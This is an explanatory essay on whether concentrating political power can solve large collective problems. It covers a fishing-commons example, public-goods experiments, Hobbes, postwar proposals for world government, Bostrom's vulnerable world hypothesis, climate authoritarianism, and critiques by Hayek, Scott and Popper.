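# Concentrating Power to Solve Large Collective Problems: The Arguments, the Historical Record and the Safeguards

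## What it means to concentrate power to solve a shared problem

Concentrating power means transferring decisions from many independent actors to one person, body or state that few others can overrule. Political thinkers have recommended it as a remedy for war, famine, overpopulation, pandemics and dangerous technology, arguing that these problems are too large for separate governments, firms or households to handle. A grand political solution is a plan to solve a large collective problem by giving one authority sweeping new powers. The argument for such a plan usually starts from a collective action problem, in which each party does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

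### Ten villages and a shared stock of fish

Suppose ten fishing villages share one stock of fish. If every village keeps to its usual fleet, each earns 100 a year. Any village can send out one extra boat, which brings in an additional catch worth 20 but takes breeding fish and so reduces later catches by 50, a loss the ten villages share equally at 5 each. The village that sends the boat gains 15 overall, whatever the other nine do. Every village faces the same choice, so all ten send a boat, and each gains 20, loses 50 and ends up with 70. A village that alone held back would earn only 55. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the same calculation in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) for herdsmen on an open pasture, where the owner of an extra animal keeps nearly all the proceeds and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing.

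If the villages set up a fisheries authority that fines any village 25 for an extra boat, a village that sends one loses 10 instead of gaining 15, so the extra boats stay in harbour. If the inspectors cost each village 2 a year, each has 98 instead of 70. Hardin called such arrangements "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" and compared them to taxes, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience.

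The authority needs inspectors in every harbour, the right to decide what counts as an extra boat, and enough force to collect fines from villages that refuse to pay. It can also use these powers against villages that haven't overfished. An inspector can report a boat that never sailed, and the village council would lose less by paying a bribe of 24 than a fine of 25. A village that has overfished can offer the same bribe, which leaves the fish unprotected as well. In the simulations of *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013), players who paid for a central punisher took over the population as long as the punisher was honest. Once cheats could bribe the punisher, that strategy was no longer dominant, and the central authority became a single point of failure.

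Honest inspectors can also do damage if they are badly informed. Suppose they judge each village correctly only 70% of the time. A village that obeys then loses an average of 7.5 a year to wrongful fines, while one that overfishes loses 17.5. The difference of 10 is less than the 15 gained from the extra boat, so every village sends its extra boat out again and ends up with 52.5, before paying for the inspectors. That is worse than having no authority. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, found the same result for two herders and a fine of 2. With a regulator who was right 70% of the time, each herder lost 1.4, but with no regulator they would have broken even. The regulator had to be right more than 75% of the time to do any good. For the villages the threshold is 80%, and a heavier fine lowers it. With a fine of 40, the extra boats stay in harbour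 even if the inspectors are right only 70% of the time, but each obedient village now loses 12 a year to wrongful fines. An ill-informed authority thus needs more power than a well-informed one to get the same result, and it uses more of that power against people who have done nothing wrong.

### Four questions about any authority

How much power the villages have handed over depends on how many matters the authority decides, who can overrule it, how long it lasts and whether people can leave. A fisheries board has very little power if it sets only boat numbers, answers to a court, needs a fresh vote every five years and lets any village withdraw. It would have a great deal if it also ran the schools and the police, heard appeals against its own decisions and sat for life.

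| | How many matters it decides | Who can overrule it | How long it lasts | Whether people can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | One: what each person owes under laws that others wrote | Courts, ministers, the legislature | Indefinitely | Yes, by emigrating, though a few states tax citizens abroad |
| Wartime cabinet | Most of the economy and a good deal of private life | The legislature, and voters once elections resume | In principle, until the war ends | Hardly, while the war lasts |
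| One-party state | Any matter the party chooses | Nobody outside the party leadership | Until the party splits or falls | Often only with the party's permission |
| World government (hypothetical) | Whatever its charter allows, or everything if it can rewrite the charter | No outside state, only its own internal checks | Possibly for ever | No, since there is nowhere else to go |

Power can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. A tax office is as permanent as anything in the table, but hardly anyone fears it, because its remit is narrow and a judge can reverse its decisions. Between 1940 and 1945, Britain's government had broad power. It could requisition property and direct people into jobs, and Parliament put off the general election year after year. Yet its leaders could still be removed. Parliament had brought down Neville Chamberlain in May 1940, and voters removed Winston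 Churchill in July 1945. Exit, meaning people's ability to leave, is a separate check. East Germany walled off West Berlin in 1961 because so many of its citizens were leaving. A world government in charge of a single matter, such as nuclear material, would rank low on scope but offer no exit.

The far end of all four scales is a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, a situation the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes in *Extreme power concentration*. Nobody is close to that today. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income. Law is only part of the reason. A forum post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, points out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could stall.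 Who can overrule an authority in practice can therefore differ widely from who can overrule it in law.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much the second question matters. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put 384 people into groups of four to play thirty rounds of a game in which each member chose how much of 20 tokens to give to a common pool. One randomly chosen member of each group could punish the others at no cost throughout the game, and nobody could punish the punisher. About 83% of punishers at least once punished someone who had given more than they had themselves, and this abuse grew over the rounds. Letting everyone see each member's contribution roughly halved the average amount of abuse where the punisher could wipe out the others' earnings, but had no such effect where the punisher was weaker.

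In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) ran a similar game with 350 people in groups of five. Members of some groups could give their power to punish to whomever they liked and change their choice every round, and contributions in those groups rose slightly. When the researchers imposed the same pattern of power on other groups, contributions fell. Ten of the 27 groups with free choice still failed, mostly because they did not settle on a member who reliably punished free riders.

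The power of recall may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. In Gross and colleagues' game, punishers paid for every punishment and the most powerful members earned less than average, while Hoeft and Mill's punishers could profit by pressuring others. Profit does seem to matter. The review *Punishment* reports an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and gained nothing from punishing. These experiments involved small groups and small sums, so they can only suggest what a cabinet or a ruling party would do.

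### What "repaying its costs" requires

An authority is worthwhile if people end up better off with it than they would have been without it, after subtracting every harm it causes. The answer depends heavily on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. Compared with a free-for-all, the fisheries authority is worth 28 a year to each village. If the villages would otherwise have struck their own bargain and policed it themselves, leaving each with 95 a year, the authority is worth only 3. Ostrom complained that writers on policy had almost entirely ignored this possibility, in which the users of a resource write their own contract and pay an enforcer only to uphold terms they have all accepted. Ten villages may be few enough to manage it. The economist Mancur Olson, whose argument Ostrom recounts, held that larger groups would not act in their common interest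 without coercion or some other special device. The counterfactual also includes any trend that was under way before the authority arrived, so the authority gets no credit for that trend.

The next thing to count is direct harm, meaning deaths, lost income and coercion. Deaths are usually measured as excess deaths, the number above what would be expected had the event or policy not occurred, so this measure also depends on a counterfactual. Coercion should be counted separately, even where nobody dies and output rises. Income figures leave out the loss of the right to choose where to work or whether to have a child, and there is no agreed way to convert that loss into money.

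Political harm is harder to measure because it comes late. It occurs when people keep power after its original purpose has gone, or when they or their successors abuse it. The first director of the fisheries authority may use its inspectors scrupulously, but a later director who inherits them may not. Hardin acknowledged in a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib that a managed commons is only as good as its management, and that good management is not guaranteed to last. 80,000 Hours adds that people who hold great power will probably use it to entrench themselves, so any harm they do could last a very long time. An assessment made five years after the authority begins work will measure the effect on fish stocks but miss most of the political harm.

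The last item is a small chance of very large harm. Suppose an authority produces a gain of 1 unit a year and carries a 1% chance of ending in a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The expected loss (probability times size) is 10 units, or ten years of gain. Yet a historical record of thirty such authorities would have about a 74% chance (0.99 to the thirtieth power) of containing no disaster at all. The same arithmetic can favour concentration if the authority exists to prevent the rare disaster. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, some level of technology will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

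### Why famous cases mislead

Most people argue about concentrated power from a few examples that are famous because of how they turned out. A great famine under a dictator shows that concentrated power can kill on a vast scale, but not how often it does. Estimating that would also require looking at dictatorships that had no famine and famines that happened without a dictator. People also tend to overlook the quiet failures of weak or divided authority. Ostrom notes that by 1989, catches of cod, flounder and haddock on the Georges Bank off New England had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level, under laws that the government enforced only erratically.

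Studying only famous successes can also mislead. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) examined the belief that repressing organised labour helps a poor country to grow. Scholars had based this belief on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while repressing their unions. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions that were illegal or wholly under state control, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression was associated with 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world the figure was 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The wider sample therefore removed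 the original reason for believing the theory, but Geddes noted that so simple a test could not disprove it, since a study that allowed for other differences between countries might still find an effect.

The end date of a comparison also affects its result. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, recalls that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and sent Yuri Gagarin into space, but later collapsed. An observer in 1961 had good reason to be impressed. Including every existing country does not fully solve the problem either. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that such samples mislead when the factor being studied affects which states survive, because the states that disappeared are missing from the data.

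*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies, attributes many disputes about selection bias to disagreement over the proper frame of comparison. The record of concentrated power looks good if tax offices and fisheries boards count, and dreadful if only regimes with unlimited scope and no exit do. A grand political solution normally requires far more power than a tax office has, so the fair comparison is with authorities that held similar powers on all four scales.

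### Where the four views part

Advocates of a single strong authority hold that some problems will ruin everyone unless one body can compel cooperation. Opponents reply that such a body would lack the knowledge to solve the problem and would eventually use its power against its subjects. Defenders of constitutional dictatorship would let existing law grant broad authority in a crisis for a stated purpose and a limited time, as Rome did for centuries with its dictators. Supporters of polycentric governance think that people can usually solve shared problems through many overlapping authorities, with no single one in charge.

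The four positions differ on three questions: whether concentrated authority works as promised, whether its holders give it back, and whether the threat of extinction changes the case for concentrating power. The case for temporary authority depends most on the second, because a time limit nobody can enforce leaves its defenders with the permanent ruler they meant to avoid. The threat of extinction complicates all four positions, since people who expect concentrated power to do badly in ordinary matters may still accept it if they believe nobody will survive otherwise.

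## The case for a single strong authority

Most arguments for a single strong authority derive from one that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes asked how people would live with no government, and concluded that they would do better to hand all their power to one ruler or assembly.

### From insecurity to a sovereign

Hobbes started from the premise that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. People of similar ability also have similar hopes, and when two of them want something only one can have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a good field must expect others to join forces and seize it, and the new owners then face the same danger.

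Distrust makes matters worse, because the most reasonable defence for someone who fears attack is to attack first and keep subduing others until nobody is left who could be a threat. This can happen even if most people are peaceful, because a few enjoy conquest for its own sake, and the rest, who would be content with what they have, can't survive for long by defence alone. People also fight over their reputation, sometimes because of just a word or a smile.

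Hobbes defined war as the whole period when people are known to be ready to fight, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. People in that condition farm, build and trade little because they can't rely on keeping the proceeds. He admitted that the whole world had probably never lived this way at once. His evidence was that countries fall into a similar condition during civil wars, and that his readers locked their doors and chests even though they had laws and armed officers to protect them.

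Hobbes then rejected less drastic remedies. He argued that promises to keep the peace fail because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small alliance fails because a slightly larger one can beat it, and a large crowd with no common direction quarrels over how to use its strength. He also rejected appointing a commander for a single battle or war, since the allies would fight each other once their common enemy had gone. If he was right, the temporary authority that defenders of constitutional dictatorship want would only postpone the conflict.

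For Hobbes, the remaining option was a permanent sovereign. Each person gives up the right to govern himself, on condition that everyone else does the same, and accepts as his own whatever the sovereign does for the common peace. The political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, notes that Hobbes knew such power could have evil consequences, including the persecution of innocent people. But Hobbes thought perpetual war was much worse. He offered subjects little recourse against a sovereign who failed to protect them, beyond the right to stop obeying when obedience would cost them their lives.

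### World government after 1945

Hobbes did not think that states needed a sovereign above them. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but observed that their subjects could still work and prosper. His argument for a sovereign therefore extends to states only if war between them becomes as ruinous as a war of everyone against everyone. After the atomic bombings of August 1945, many people thought it had become that ruinous.

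The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the first to call for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He did so in an article, since republished by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, that he was writing on 9 August 1945 when he learned that a second atomic bomb had fallen on Nagasaki. The authority would take over all existing bombs, bomb factories and uranium supplies, with enough troops to guard them. Lippincott's *Russell's leviathan*, published in 1990, traces the idea back to the First World War. In 1916 Russell had objected to a proposed league of nations that relied on national armies, because the old rivalries would continue inside it. By 1945 he was writing that every valid argument Hobbes had given for government was also valid for international government.

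Einstein reached a similar conclusion in *Control of Atomic Bomb* in the autumn of 1945. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that the journalist Raymond Swing had written the article for him. Einstein thought wars were inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, and that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to commit all their military strength to a world government. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its fear of the American bomb, and smaller countries could choose whether to join. He said he feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared another war more. If nations did not agree to form a world government, he expected the winner of a future war to impose one.

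Einstein's proposal went well beyond controlling weapons. His world government could intervene in any country where a minority was oppressing the majority, and he named Argentina and Spain. He conceded that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but he didn't consider that a threat to peace and saw no need to change it. The new authority would have had wide discretion over which governments to tolerate, and its founders would have started with an exemption. By 1947 he had also decided that members should have no right to secede. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reproduces an extract in which he accepted that this created a risk of civil war.

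Russell later said that a world authority would need "irresistible military power", but that its forces would not have to be very large once nations had disarmed down to police level. The Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell* quotes the passage, which dates from 1961. He may be right about the world after disarmament, but getting there is much harder, because each state has to disarm while it still distrusts the others. Lippincott quotes the political philosopher Alan Ryan's complaint that Russell never explained how people who get into a war of all against all can get out of it, or why their new ruler would be any better.

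Russell had an answer to the first half of that complaint. In August 1945 he already thought a voluntary agreement was utopian, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, did fail. His fallback was for the United States to use its temporary monopoly on atomic weapons to force all other countries to disarm, if necessary through one or two short wars. He doubted that it would do so. Failing that, he hoped one country would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace. According to David Blitz, a historian of Russell's pacifism, Einstein disagreed with Russell in 1947 about the roles of the United States and the Soviet Union and about what to do first.

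Their predictions have not come true. In *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World-State"), Russell expected that by the end of the twentieth century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under one government with a monopoly on the most important weapons. He made the same forecast in a 1950 essay, and UnHerd (2021) pointed out that none of the three had happened. A world with divided authority clearly can survive for decades with nuclear weapons, but scholars still disagree about how much luck it took. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites an estimate based on near misses that put the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50%. It also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low.

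### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In his paper, Bostrom makes the case for strong authority without predicting any particular war or disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that people can't put a drawn ball back.

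To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the American government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would find the method anyway.

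After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries. They would need informers, constant searches and perhaps summary executions to enforce the ban, and many cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, states collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technology continues to develop, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Of the 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion. That is more than double the share of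 humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but the war Einstein feared would have killed about four times as large a share. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance or value national sovereignty might accept much more surveillance or much less sovereignty to prevent a disaster of this size.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Bostrom defines it by three features:

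- States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even by acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

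### How the world could be vulnerable

Easily made nuclear weapons would be what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation. Even if only one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people. A technology that does more harm per attack can be harder to use and still be a Type-1 vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

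In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states, that have good reasons to use a devastating weapon. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could be fairly sure that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because its submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side fired first would have survived more or less intact, or might have believed it would, and both sides would have known this. Their fear of each other could have started a war neither wanted, much as distrust does among individuals in Hobbes's state of nature.

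In a Type-2b vulnerability, as with the overfished stock, very many people each have a reason to do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which drivers and factory owners with ordinary motives would put the world on course for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3.

Bostrom's last category, Type-0, covers accidents caused by a hidden risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly found that it would not. In 1954, other American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Humanity was lucky that the mistake was about the bomb's yield and not about whether the atmosphere would ignite.

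An accident counts as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without rivalry. If the Los Alamos scientists had known of a 1% risk to the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first, the cause would have been competition, which is Type-2a. Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but their analysis could contain an error too.

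### Why smaller measures might not be enough

Governments could try to restrain technology itself. Bostrom thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate for ever. He does favour holding back particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective technologies. This gives people more time to develop defences, but it does not help for long if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or is impossible.

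Deterrence fails against the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction regardless of what happened to them. Censoring a dangerous discovery fails once someone else makes it. Controls on materials have worked reasonably well for plutonium, but they would not have worked if nuclear weapons could be made from something as common as glass.

Education or screening might reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving that number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Reducing the willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 then lowers the chance of devastation by about 8%, because 4,000 would be enough in most of the cases where 8,000 would be.

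Greater altruism would also do little to prevent damage done by ordinary people. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2%, that would prevent disaster only where the saving fell between the old threshold and 2%. Changing attitudes is more likely to help where the outcome depends on only a few states. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

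None of this makes targeted controls useless. Bostrom himself recommends closer monitoring of biology laboratories, background checks on their staff and tighter control of DNA synthesis as sensible places to start. His point is that each covers only some of the possible black balls. Protection against most of them would require extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance between them. The mix depends on the kind of danger:

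| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nuclear weapons) | Essential | Also essential if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Little direct help, and may make states more dangerous to each other | Essential |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Needed only where the damaging acts are hard to observe | Needed to stop states leaving the effort to others |
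| Type-0 (a disastrous experiment) | Little help | Helps only if it holds everyone back while scientists check the risk |

A pathogen that one person could release to kill billions would require both. Every state would have to watch its people closely, because a single exception would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom compares a country that refused on privacy grounds, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists. The case for central authority does not cover the bottom row of the table, because a world government that wrongly believed an experiment was safe would go ahead and destroy the world, just as a national government would.

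### What the policing would look like

Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both computers and other people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the ways such a system could be used.

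Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. At that hypothetical price, he thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. He expects that if several cities had been destroyed, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that cannot tell plotters from everyone else has the same problem as the ill-informed fisheries inspectors, but its penalties are much heavier.

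Bostrom doubts that waiting until a specific danger appears would leave enough time to act. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, and scrapping most of their weapons would have greatly reduced it and saved trillions of dollars, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited cuts. A surveillance system would also take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within a week of its publication.

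He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is dangerous even if nobody intends to switch it on. One safeguard would be to design it to run only with the consent of several independent parties, each of which sees only what it needs. He leaves open whether that would work in practice. The safeguard would be hardest to maintain in a crisis, when the authorities would have the best excuse for overriding a party that refused.

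### What Bostrom leaves undecided

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even under the present semi-anarchic conditions.

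Nielsen disputes the argument that the friendly view is plausible because no easy method of destruction has turned up so far. He replies that very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, whereas a scientist with a good theory can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, whose inhabitants would hardly know what fire was until somebody learned enough chemistry to set the whole surface alight. The example shows that a hidden black ball is conceivable, but not how likely one is on Earth.

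Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis, if true, provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that other considerations might outweigh that reason. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no overall verdict and says almost nothing about the difficulties, which he considers well known and does not dismiss. The powers he has in mind would serve only to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. However, the hypothesis does not require these powers to have a legitimate origin, so one superpower could impose the solution on everyone else, as Russell had once suggested.

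Bostrom's clearest warning is that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good, because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Surveillance would help them put down rebellions. Concentrated power could also cause the kind of devastation it is meant to prevent. In a note, Bostrom suggests that rulers with automated police and robot workers might be able to kill much of their own population without facing a revolt or an economic collapse, although he thinks they would usually have less reason to.

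### Authority for an environmental emergency

In the 1970s, several writers applied Hobbes's reasoning to pollution, population growth and scarce resources. The political scientist William Ophuls titled a 1973 essay *Leviathan or Oblivion?* In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that democracies could impose the necessary sacrifices in time and expected authoritarian governments to take their place.

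Mittiga applies a more careful version of the argument to climate change. He divides a government's legitimacy, its right to rule, into two parts. Foundational legitimacy depends on whether the government can keep its people safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy depends on whether it uses power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. The two are normally compatible, but when they conflict in an emergency, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because people cannot enjoy rights or democracy in a society that has collapsed. He points out that liberal democracies restricted movement and assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic and still seemed legitimate.

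Mittiga argues that governments may suspend some democratic procedures if those procedures really do prevent them from averting a climate disaster. They might restrict meat, censor climate disinformation, take over energy companies, bar people with ties to polluting industries from public office or overturn referendums against carbon taxes. He suggests that such measures should be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed. He presents the argument as a warning rather than an endorsement, and wants governments to act early so that they never face this choice. He also does not think that climate policy alone can make a fully authoritarian government such as China's legitimate, at least while some liberal democracy remains possible.

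The condition that the measures be likely to succeed is hard to meet, because a ruler with the power to close every coal mine without anyone's consent may choose to keep them open. Mittiga himself says that preventing catastrophe depends on governments' willingness as well as their ability. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that autocracies differ in how hard they try to address climate change, and that fossil fuel wealth and limits on the ruler's power together shape those efforts. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, acknowledges that democracies may do better on average but stresses that fossil fuel interests can capture policy under either system.

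Supporters of authoritarian measures can point out that nearly all rich democracies have responded inadequately to climate change, while some poorer autocracies have adopted strict policies to address it. These cases show that an autocracy can act, but they don't show that concentrating power would make a reluctant government act. The wider evidence is limited, and *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) describes a notable lack of research on authoritarian climate politics, even though such countries produce a growing share of the world's emissions.

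## The case against: why such an authority would fail or turn on its subjects

Even a well-meaning ruler has to find out what is happening, pick a remedy that works and notice when one doesn't. Opponents of concentrated authority doubt that one centre can manage this, or that well-meaning people would stay in charge for long. Some of their objections apply to any government, but the more serious ones apply mainly where nobody can overrule the people in power.

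### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. Each person knows only a fragment, and the fragments often contradict one another. Running an economy would be a problem of pure logic only if somebody knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. Much of the knowledge needed concerns a particular place and moment, such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is leaving half empty. Statistics don't capture it, because officials compile them by ignoring differences in location and quality that may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

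That person still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tens of thousands of tin users use less of it without being ordered to. Hardly any of them know why the price rose.

Hayek was arguing against central direction of a whole economy, so his argument is weaker against an authority with a narrower task. He conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, provided someone could pick the right experts. Estimating a fish stock or guarding enriched uranium mostly requires scientific knowledge. Prices also leave out harm to bystanders, which is why the ten fishing villages overfish even if each knows what fish and boats cost. Preventive policing is a harder case because it requires knowing what people intend. Cameras on everyone would record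 many of the local facts that statistics miss, but footage of a man mixing chemicals doesn't show why he is mixing them.

### Scott's four conditions for disaster

Every government and large company faces Hayek's problem, yet most cope. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott tried to explain why some state schemes failed so much more badly. He begins with the forests of Prussia and Saxony, which officials in the late eighteenth century valued mainly for the yearly revenue from their timber. The economist Bradford DeLong summarises what happened next in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of the book. Foresters planted large areas with only Norway spruce or Scotch pine and cleared the underbrush. Owners grew richer for about a century, so the scheme would have looked like a success after fifty years. But without rotting wood and animals the soil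 lost its nutrients, storms flattened whole stands of trees of the same age, and pests that attacked one species had no other trees to slow their spread.

Scott thought officials treat people in much the same way. They introduce permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers so that they can tax, conscript and govern a population they would otherwise barely know. He considered this simplification unremarkable and often useful, since welfare payments depend on it too. In his account it leads to a full disaster only in combination with three other conditions:

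- Planners hold what he called a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical confidence that science allows them to design a rational social order.
- An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
- Civil society (the associations, unions, churches and newspapers outside the state) is too weak to resist.

Ordinary democracies have plenty of simplification and a fair amount of high modernism, but Scott believed that the same vision could "spur reform" where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. The danger comes from an authoritarian state and a broken civil society, which he observed tend to appear together after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse. People are therefore most likely to want a strong authority when they are least able to correct it.

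Tanzania is one of Scott's main cases. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages, where it hoped to provide schools, hospitals, clean water and tractors. Many families ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding spread cholera and livestock diseases. Scott thought the farmers limited the damage by running away, smuggling and stalling, and that the weakness of the Tanzanian state helped them. A more capable government with the same plan would probably have done more harm.

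Scott argues that the plans failed because any working village or factory depends on habits and improvisation that nobody has written down. Workers can bring production almost to a halt by following every rule to the letter. DeLong points out that Hayek had already made this argument and that Scott gives him little acknowledgement. Scott drew a different conclusion from Hayek, writing that his book was not a case for unfettered markets, because large companies also impose uniformity as long as it is profitable. DeLong, a Keynesian and a social democrat, accepts Hayek's argument about central planning but rejects his view that political efforts to reduce inequality tend towards totalitarianism.

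DeLong also asks why Scott opened with German forestry rather than England's agricultural revolution, in which systematic experiment taught farmers how to rotate crops and feed the soil. The complaint is fair, because a book about failures can't show how often states that meet all four conditions end in disaster. Such a book can still support the claim that disasters require all four conditions, since one disaster that lacked any of them would refute it.

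### Learning from mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper was more concerned with whether planners can discover their mistakes than with what they know at the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces his political writing to the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, and to the Second World War. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian social engineering, which rebuilds society according to a blueprint, with piecemeal social engineering, which changes one institution at a time. The piecemeal politician looks for and fights "the greatest and most urgent evils" rather than pursuing the greatest ultimate good. Popper thought each generation, including the living one, has a claim not to be made unhappy for the sake of a distant ideal.

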